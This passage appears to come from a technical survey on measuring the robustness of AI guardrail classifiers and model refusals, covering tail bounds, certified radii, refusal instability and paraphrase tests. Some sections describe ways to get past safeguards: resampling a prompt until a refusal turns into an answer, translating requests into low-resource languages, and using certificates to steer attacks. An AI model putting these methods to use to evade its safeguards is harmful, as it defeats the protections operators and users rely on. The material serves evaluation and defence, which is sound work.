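Lezeau and Lotz do this for a single hidden layer of sigmoid units with rational weights. For example, with one input x, let y = e⁻ˣ. Then σ(x) = 1/(1 + y) and σ(2x) = 1/(1 + y²). Multiplying the score σ(x) + σ(2x) − 1 by both denominators gives 1 − y³. The denominators are positive, so the score and the polynomial are zero at the same inputs, and the much tighter limits for polynomials apply. If the weights are fractions such as 1/2 and 3/4, using their common denominator to define y = e^(−x/4) turns them into the integers 2 and 3. Let L be the largest absolute value of these integers (in this section, L is not a Lipschitz constant).

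For a layer of width w, the share of inputs with C_p above t is at most (m(m − 1)/2)·H·wⁿ/t, where

K = 2^(n(n−1)/2) · (2nL)ⁿ · (2n²L + 1)ⁿ

H = 2ⁿn(2L + 1)ⁿ + 2K(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ − n2ⁿ⁻¹)

The width now enters only as wⁿ, so with two inputs, doubling it multiplies the bound by four.

For a network with two inputs, ten hidden units, two classes and weights of −1, 0 or 1, we have n = 2, w = 10 and L = 1. Then K = 2 × 4² × 9² = 2,592 and H = 72 + 5,184 = 5,256, and the bound is 525,600/t. Since no share exceeds 100%, the bound is informative only when t exceeds 525,600.

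Most of H comes from the curvature terms, which shrink faster than 1/t as the layer gets thinner. A refined version of the bound keeps them separate:

1,760/t + 51,841,760/t²

The 1,760 comes from a proof that no straight line crosses this boundary at more than 440 isolated points. The refined bound drops below 100% at t ≈ 8,100. The general theorem, applied to the same network, gives about 8.5 × 10²¹/t:

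| Threshold t | General theorem | Simple bound | Refined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No information | No information | 69% |
| 100,000 | No information | No information | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No information | 53% | 0.18% |

Even the refined bound is probably far too high for a typical network of this size. A straight boundary gives a share of at most about 1.3/t in a disk, while the term 1,760/t allows for a boundary that winds back and forth hundreds of times. L = 1 is also the most favorable choice. If the weights are multiples of 1/128 between −1 and 1, L can be 128, and the refined bound is uninformative until t reaches about 120 million.

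Some networks have very convoluted boundaries. Lezeau and Lotz construct a family of networks that includes one with two inputs and 24 units whose score is positive in at least 16 separate regions. For a fixed number of inputs n, the number of these regions grows in proportion to wⁿ, and so does the number of points where the boundary is perpendicular to a given direction. The exponent in their upper limit on the number of such points therefore cannot be lowered. It is still unknown whether the bound on the share of fragile inputs is equally tight.

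### The conjecture for deeper networks

In a second hidden layer, sigmoids act on other sigmoids, and the substitution no longer produces a polynomial. Lezeau and Lotz conjecture that the number of boundary points perpendicular to a given direction is still at most

constant × (w₁ · w₂ · … · w_ℓ)ⁿ

for sigmoid networks with ℓ hidden layers of widths w₁ to w_ℓ, each at least n. The weights must again be rational, and the constant may depend on n, ℓ and L but not on the widths. For two inputs and three layers of ten units, the product term is a million. The corresponding factor in the general theorem, 2^(h(h−1)/2) with h = 30, is about 10¹³¹.

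The conjecture is modeled on the upper bound for the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network, which has the same form. Bianchini and Scarselli built networks with two units per layer in which the number of separate regions roughly doubles with each layer. This growth is compatible with the conjecture, because each added layer of two units at least doubles the product term. Proving the conjecture would not be enough for a tail bound, which also requires similar limits for flat slices through the boundary.

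### Thousands of dimensions and real prompts

These theorems currently give no useful bound for language models. With a hidden state of n = 4,096 entries, the factor 2^(n(n−1)/2) in K has about 2.5 million digits. The conjecture wouldn't help much, because its exponent is also n.

High dimension itself makes large condition numbers common, even for a linear score, so the proof is not the only reason the bound grows with dimension. Suppose hidden states with 4,096 entries are normally distributed around a point p on a flat boundary, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A typical state is √4,096 = 64 units from p, but its distance from the boundary depends on only one direction and is typically less than 1. C_p is the ratio of these two distances, and half of the states have a C_p above 95. In two dimensions, the median would be 1.4. A threshold that marks unusually fragile inputs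 in a small problem may therefore describe nearly every input to a language model.

For large t, the true share of fragile inputs in this example is about 51/t. The general theorem, applied to the same linear score, gives an upper bound of about 8,192/t, which is about 160 times as high.

Real prompts form a discrete set, so they don't follow a normal distribution, and their hidden states tend to cluster by topic and wording instead of spreading equally in all directions. Training tends to push the boundary away from typical examples, which makes fragile inputs rarer than the volume of the layer suggests, but people who write borderline requests make such inputs more common.

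The bound can be extended to other distributions, but in high dimensions even a modest mismatch with the uniform distribution makes it useless. If the density of the real inputs is nowhere more than M times the uniform density, their fragile share is at most M times the bound. When the real inputs are uniform in a ball of half the assumed radius, M is 4 in two dimensions and 2^4,096 in 4,096 dimensions.

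### Measuring the share on a test set

An evaluator can avoid assuming a distribution by sampling from the real one. Two earlier papers took a step toward this by defining robustness in terms of probability. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) requires a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over its inputs. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) estimates the probability that a random input violates a chosen property. Because violations can be very rare, it uses multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance of success.

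For a guardrail, the sample is a test set of prompts. If the evaluator has certificates, the natural summary is certified accuracy as a function of radius, because the value at a single radius doesn't show how quickly the share of certified inputs falls at larger radii.

The evaluator can rank the test inputs by condition number C and report quantiles, such as the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles. For each input, a search gives a lower limit on C, and a certificate r gives the upper limit ‖x‖/r. Limits that hold for every input also hold for every quantile. Suppose the 95th percentile is 40 according to the search and 300 according to the certificates. The true 95th percentile on the test set then lies between 40 and 300, provided both methods examined the same classifier and the certificates are valid. Inputs without a certificate have an upper limit of infinity, but the upper limit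 on the 95th percentile stays finite if they make up less than 5% of the test set.

The test set is a sample, so each figure needs a confidence interval. If 30 of 1,000 prompts have an estimated C above 100, the share is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 2.0% to 4.3%. If none do, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%. For the 95th percentile, the interval runs from about the 936th to the 965th smallest value. A thousand prompts can't give an upper limit for the 99.9th percentile, because there is a 37% chance that they include none of the most fragile 0.1%. An attacker who tries 1,000 random prompts therefore has a 63% chance of finding at least one of those most fragile prompts.

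These intervals assume that the prompts are independent draws from a stated population. Counting ten paraphrases of one request as ten independent prompts makes the interval too narrow. The intervals also describe only one trained model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies strongly between networks that differ only in their random training seed. An evaluator comparing training methods therefore has to train several models with each method.

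### Why an average hides the fragile tail

Suppose 100 inputs all have size 1, and 99 are 1 unit from the boundary while one is 0.001 units from it. The average distance is 0.99, which barely reflects the fragile input. The average condition number is about 11, although 99 inputs have C = 1 and the fragile one has C = 1,000.

The mean of C is infinite if the share of inputs with C above t falls in proportion to 1/t, as it does for a straight boundary in the disk. The average over a test set then tends to grow with the size of the set, because larger sets contain more extreme cases. Bürgisser and colleagues instead bound the mean of the logarithm of C, which is finite. This mean corresponds to the average number of digits lost to rounding, but it gives little weight to the few inputs an attacker would look for.

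Research on randomized smoothing has often relied on the average certified radius, counting mislabeled inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compare two classifiers on a test set with equal numbers of two classes. One gives every input the same label, so it is right half the time. The other labels every input correctly on 90% of noisy copies. With a noise scale of 1 and an error probability of 0.1%, their average radii are:

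| Noisy copies per input | Always the same label | Correct on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier scores higher. A guardrail that labeled every prompt harmless would thus rank above one that labeled every prompt correctly. Certified accuracy at each radius shows the difference. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier certifies 50% of inputs at every radius up to 3.8, while the other classifier certifies 100% up to about 1.26 and none beyond.

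The average favors easy inputs because the radius rises steeply when the vote is nearly unanimous. Raising the share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0% to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that this bias had affected research. On CIFAR-10, the leading training methods raised the average radius but did worse on hard inputs than plain training with noise. The researchers achieved the highest average radius to date on that dataset by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones.

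They recommend reporting the whole distribution of the share of correct votes across the test set. Readers can use it to calculate certified accuracy at any radius and to see how many inputs the classifier gets wrong. The mean certified edits that Huang and colleagues report for text should be read with the same caution, since a mean of about 12 could describe emails that nearly all withstand 12 edits, or a mixture in which half withstand 24 and the rest withstand none.

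## Measuring guardrail classifiers and refusals

Some guardrails end in a linear head, a last layer that applies a linear function and a sigmoid to the language model's final hidden state h. For these guardrails, the exact distance to the boundary is

Δ(h) = |w·h + b − logit(τ)| / ‖w‖

where logit(τ) = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the total w·h + b at which the score equals the threshold τ.

Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrails of this kind, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on ToxiGen, a large set of machine-generated hate speech and harmless text. The Llama guardrail flags records that score above 0.80, which corresponds to a total of 1.39. It gave one harmful record a score of 0.003, a total of −5.81, which puts it 7.19/‖w‖ from the boundary, on the harmless side. A correctly flagged record with a score of 0.99 lies 3.21/‖w‖ from the boundary. Flipping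 the wrong label on the first record would therefore take a change more than twice as large as flipping the correct label on the second.

### From single prompts to regions of harm

Kezins and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a whole kind of content rather than individual records. They took the hidden states of 10,000 harmful ToxiGen records, drew regions around them, and checked whether each classifier flags every point in those regions.

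The simplest region is a box that limits each coordinate to the range found among the records. The researchers first rotated the coordinates to fit the data's main directions, and rotated the weights in the same way so that no score changed. Checking a box takes a single calculation. The total w·h + b has one term per coordinate, and the coordinates can vary independently within the box, so the total is smallest at the corner where every coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit. This corner also has the lowest score, because the sigmoid rises with the total. If the corner passes the threshold, so does every other point in the box, and if it fails, it is a counterexample.

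Kezins and colleagues found counterexamples for every classifier in every configuration, whether they drew one box around all the records or separate boxes around clusters of similar ones.

A box can fail even if the classifier flags every record in it. For example, with weights (0.6, 0.8), a constant of −4.5 and a threshold of 0.5, any positive total counts as harmful. Two harmful records with states at (3, 5) and (6, 2.5) have totals of 1.3 and 1.1, so the classifier flags both. But the unrotated box around them has a corner at (3, 2.5), far from either record, where the total is −0.7 and the classifier flags nothing.

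Rotation solves the problem in this example because the tightest rotated box is just the line segment between the two states. It helps much less in high dimensions. Suppose 10,000 hidden states have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, all with the same spread and the same weight. The lowest-scoring state is about 3.9 standard deviations below the average score, while the worst corner of the box is about 246 standard deviations below, so a classifier that flagged all 10,000 records by a wide margin could easily fail this test.

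To answer this objection, Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the 10,000 records themselves. Some records scored far below the thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. The failures are real, but the box adds little to the evidence for them. A single box around all the records must fail if the classifier misses even one, and ordinary testing finds the missed records without a box. The labels are also open to some doubt. In one low-scoring exchange printed in the paper, the prompt is a list of insults about women and the response is an irrelevant remark about news articles, so people could disagree about whether the response is harmful.

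Even a box that passed would enclose only some harmful records. A single box built from 9,900 records enclosed 23% of 100 new harmful records for Llama, compared with 83% for GPT-2. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm widely. The number of dimensions probably explains part of the gap. In any given coordinate, a new record has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, the box would enclose 44% of new records with the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's hidden state and 86% with the 768 usual for GPT-2.

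### Coverage as a probability

Kezins and colleagues also modeled the harmful records with one or more normal distributions and computed what share of them the classifier would flag. If records follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, their linear scores are also normally distributed, with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so the share above the threshold has a simple formula.

They used two thresholds. The optimal one best balances the two kinds of error on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test records. The pessimistic one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful records. For Llama the two coincide:

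| Guardrail | Threshold | Harmful test records flagged | Harmless test records flagged | Modeled coverage of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, optimal | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 55% |
| BERT, pessimistic | 0.13 | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-2, optimal | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90% |
| GPT-2, pessimistic | 0.15 | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 98% |
| Llama, both | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% |

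The lower threshold raises the share of harmful records BERT catches from 55% to 100%, but it also flags 59 of 100 harmless records. Because the threshold is set at the lowest score among 100 harmful records, it should still miss about one in 101 further harmful records from the same source.

The modeled coverage fits the test results poorly. BERT caught 86 of 100 harmful records, but its modeled coverage is only 55%. The coverage model is a single normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the data, so 55% means the average total is only about an eighth of a standard deviation above the threshold. Either the 100 test records were easier than the other 9,900, or the totals are too skewed for a normal curve to fit well.

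Llama caught all 100 but has a coverage of 80%. The researchers had to ignore correlations between the coordinates here, because estimating them would have taken far more records. This can distort the result. For example, with weights (0.6, 0.8), two coordinates with a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9 produce totals with a standard deviation of 0.37. Ignoring the correlation raises the calculated standard deviation to 1. If the average total is 1 above the threshold, the true coverage is 99.7%, but the calculation without the correlation gives 84%.

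These percentages are therefore calculated from a fitted curve. Counting how many of the 10,000 records pass the threshold would measure coverage directly, and the exact distance formula would show how many of them pass only narrowly.

If a box passes, the guarantee covers every prompt whose hidden state lies inside it. A failed box doesn't show that an attacker could type a prompt that causes the failure, because the counterexample may be a hidden state that no prompt produces. The method also checks only the head, so it gives no bound on how far a small rewording can move the hidden state.

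### When the label itself is random

A linear head gives the same hidden state the same score every time. Many systems also rely on the language model itself to refuse harmful requests. The model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

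Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation with 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets. Four models answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. A judge model labeled each one as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its responses that have the most common label. The table gives the average index and the share of prompts that received more than one label:

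| Model | Average index, all 20 runs | Mixed labels, all 20 runs | Mixed labels, 5 runs at temperature 0 | Mixed labels, 5 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

Averaged over the models, the index within a single temperature fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.

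The share of prompts with mixed labels rises with the number of runs. If a prompt has a 5% chance of an unusual label on each run, that label will appear at least once in five runs 23% of the time and in 20 runs 64% of the time. Shares from two evaluations are comparable only if both used the same number of runs.

Mixed labels at temperature 0 have two other causes. Rounding can change a token when the two highest scores are almost equal, as Du and colleagues found. The other prompts in the batch can also change the output, because they affect the order of additions. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran fixed prompts at temperature 0 and, for this second reason, got exactly the same text in only 12% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. The refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. If two models differ by less than that on a single prompt set, the difference may be noise,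 although these changes largely canceled out in the averages.

The other cause of the instability is the judge, which sometimes labels identical responses differently. Larsen found that it did this for 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5 gave the same response five times, and for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama. When Larsen counted only responses on which two different judges agreed, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models whose responses both judges had labeled, so much of the instability remained.

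For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single response is one of the five. If a model refused a prompt exactly half the time and never gave partial answers, a response would still match the majority 69% of the time.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each response as a trial with a fixed probability of failure. In a first test on one small model, 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. A larger test used four models and about 225 prompts. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar scores on a standard benchmark, and most estimates stabilized only after 20 to 50 samples.

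Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt up to three times underestimates the risk. This is true if risk means the chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5.5%, that chance is 16% with three samples and 94% with 50. But the expected share of failures is the same for any number of samples, so more samples make the estimated failure rate more precise without raising it on average.

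### Why a stability score is not a distance

Let q(x) be the probability that a model refuses prompt x. If we label each prompt with its more likely outcome, the decision boundary is where q = 1/2. We can estimate how far q is from 1/2 at one prompt by running that prompt repeatedly. The boundary distance is how much the prompt has to change before q reaches 1/2.

Suppose q = σ(kt), where σ is the sigmoid and t is a prompt's position along some direction. A prompt with q = 0.9 is then 2.2/k from the boundary, which is 2.2 units if k = 1 and 0.22 if k = 10. Larsen's index would be about 0.9 for both prompts, although one is ten times as fragile. As with any margin, converting q into a distance also requires its slope. Randomized smoothing can convert a share of votes into a radius only because its noise changes the input, whereas a new random seed doesn't change the prompt.

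At temperature 0 with exact arithmetic, every prompt would have a perfect index of 1, even if changing one word would turn the refusal into an answer. A prompt can also be far from any wording that would turn the refusal into an answer, yet still get an answer when someone sends it again unchanged. If a model refuses a prompt with a probability of 0.9, sending it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Larsen found at least one full compliance for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. At the observed rates, half of those 454 would take an average of two attempts or fewer to produce one.

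### Refusals across paraphrases

Paraphrase tests change the input. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) started from 2,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and generated five variants of each, which left about 10,000 prompts after filtering. They ran nine models at temperature 0 and counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "not allowed".

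For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then scored how much the refused prompt differed from these in its token embeddings, in the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and in how predictable the whole text was to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with a score of at least 0.75:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
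|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost equally often but had very different confusion rates. Anonto and colleagues take this to mean that Mistral's refusals are less consistent with its other decisions.

The score is a doubtful measure of fragility because all three of its parts grow as two prompts become less alike. If a model refused one prompt and accepted a nearly identical one, the pair would score close to zero, even though the refused prompt would be next to the boundary. The accepted neighbors can also come from other requests, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt.

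For a simpler measure, evaluators could use the same data to report the smallest number of word edits between each refused prompt and an accepted variant of the same request. This would be an upper bound on the refused prompt's boundary distance. If the model accepts a variant four edits away, for example, the distance is at most four edits. The measure would cover only harmless prompts, so it couldn't show how easily a harmful request gets through.

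### Small margins and missed refusals

Language models refuse harmful requests much less often in languages that are rare in their training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models on translated requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages, but only 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

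The researchers tested one possible explanation, that the models don't recognize harm in these languages. They subtracted the average hidden state of harmless prompts in the widely used languages from that of harmful ones, which gave them a direction. A prompt's harmfulness score is how far its hidden state extends along that direction. In most of the other languages, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused.

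But the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downward. Suppose harmful prompts in English score about 3 and harmless ones about 0, with a threshold of 1.5. If harmful prompts in Khmer average 1.4, the classifier misses more than half of them, although a threshold of 0.7 would still separate the two groups.

Aziz and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on ten such directions and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. When the classifier flagged a prompt, they added the harmfulness direction to the hidden state to make a refusal more likely, and otherwise they removed it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. These figures are probably a little high, because in a check of 600 responses, the judge model's labels differed from human annotators' on 45, and in 32 of these it had labeled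 an answer as a refusal.

Harmful prompts that the models still answered had smaller average margins than those that the intervention corrected. The margin here is the gap between the classifier's total and its threshold, ignoring the sign, and its scale differs between models:

| Model | Average margin, harmful prompts newly refused | Average margin, harmful prompts still answered | Share of still-answered prompts that the classifier had flagged |
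|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 67.8% (869 of 1,281) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 6.3% (20 of 315) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 50.3% (898 of 1,786) |

For Gemma, nearly all remaining failures were prompts on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, so a better threshold could fix many of them. For Qwen, two-thirds of the remaining failures were on the correct side. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still answered many of them. These flagged and answered prompts made up 52.1% of all harmful prompts.

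Small margins can't explain these errors, because the label was right and the model didn't act on it. The classifier's boundary differs from the model's own boundary between refusing and answering, so a prompt far from one may be close to the other. An operator who blocks every flagged prompt needs to measure only the classifier's boundary, but one who relies on the model to refuse has to measure the model's responses.

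The averages also don't show which side of the boundary a prompt is on. A missed prompt and a barely flagged one can both have a margin of 0.3. A signed margin, positive for flagged prompts and negative for missed ones, would distinguish them.

### Stable, wrong and ambiguous labels

Training a guardrail to be stable can make it less accurate. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned six guardrails to give all paraphrases of a text the same score. When they used the paraphrases' average score as the target, labels rarely flipped, but accuracy on a separate test set fell by about one percentage point. The training had pushed scores toward "safe", and some guardrails no longer rated any text as confidently unsafe. Most of the guardrails avoided this loss of accuracy when the target instead leaned toward the less safe scores in cases where a few paraphrases looked unusually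 safe.

With the better target, the smaller ShieldGemma model's average flip rate fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, making it the most stable of the six guardrails. But its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%, no better than guessing at random between the two labels. Any report of stability therefore needs to include an error rate measured on the same kind of input.

Some flips are also correct, because the paraphrase changed the meaning. The model that filtered the paraphrases was unreliable. On a benchmark with human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were as close in meaning as the researchers required, though they could raise this share by keeping only its most confident decisions. In one of their examples, changing "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised a guardrail's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The first sentence could be a demand to keep immigrants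 out, while the second sounds like advice about computer security, so a good classifier might well treat them differently.

In other cases the right label is unclear. When Larsen sorted the harmful requests by topic, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with an average index of 0.57. Requests about self-harm were the most stable, at 0.99, though there were only 15 of them. People disagree about whether quoting a copyrighted passage is harmful, so placing such a request far from the classifier's boundary would imply more certainty than the people who set its rules have. Evaluators can allow for this by having several people label each test prompt and treating a fragile label as a clear defect only where those people agree.

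### A separate radius for dangerous flips

The boundary distance does not distinguish between types of label change, but letting a harmful prompt through is usually worse than blocking a harmless one. A summary over all prompts can hide a few harmful ones whose labels change easily, so the operator should report the distances of harmful prompts separately and assign a distance of zero to those the guardrail already misses.

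When a guardrail has more than two labels, crossing the nearest boundary may not change whether it blocks a prompt. Suppose it labels a prompt "weapons", and the boundary with "violence" is 0.1 units away while the boundary with "harmless" is 2 units away. If the guardrail blocks both "weapons" and "violence", the useful radius is 2.

In Larsen's results, the share of prompts with mixed labels depends on how partial answers are counted. With partial answers as a third label, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels on average. Counting partial answers as refusals lowered this to 11.4%, so more than half of the unstable prompts never switched between full compliance and something safer. Counting them as compliance gave 17.8%. The operator has to decide which label changes are dangerous before measuring the distance to them.

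### Does certification give security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates don't yet make models secure, mainly because a certificate can protect a wrong label. This matters most after an attack has succeeded. In the running example with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the input (3, 4) is harmful and has a certificate of 4. An attacker who moves it 5 units straight toward the boundary reaches (0, 0), which the classifier labels harmless. The operator sees only (0, 0), which has a certificate of 1. Both certificates are correct, but the second protects the label the attacker wanted.

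An attacker can also leave the certified region with a change that is small in some norms. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a certified Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees that the label stays the same when every entry changes by up to 1/64. Changing every entry by 0.02 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.28, which is outside that radius. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can guide attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving only trusted people access.

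Cullen and colleagues also worry about how people interpret the word "guarantee". An operator who believes a certified model is secure may neglect other defenses, and they think certification could then amount to "security theater". They compare certification to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that companies can use as advertising. The comparison makes the risk plausible, but it doesn't show how often operators of certified models become complacent.

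Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit in practice. A certificate does rule out some failures. If an input arrives with a certified radius of 1, no change smaller than 1 can have flipped its label on the way, because the original input would lie inside the radius and have the same label. In the example, (0, 0) could not have come from a harmful-labeled input less than 1 unit away, but the attacker succeeded by moving the input 5 units.

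The disagreement is therefore more about which changes an operator expects than about the mathematics. Rounding errors have a known maximum size, so a certificate larger than that maximum rules them out as a cause of wrong labels. The changes people can make when they write their own prompts have no such limit, so a guardrail used on those prompts still needs attack testing, monitoring and a measured error rate.
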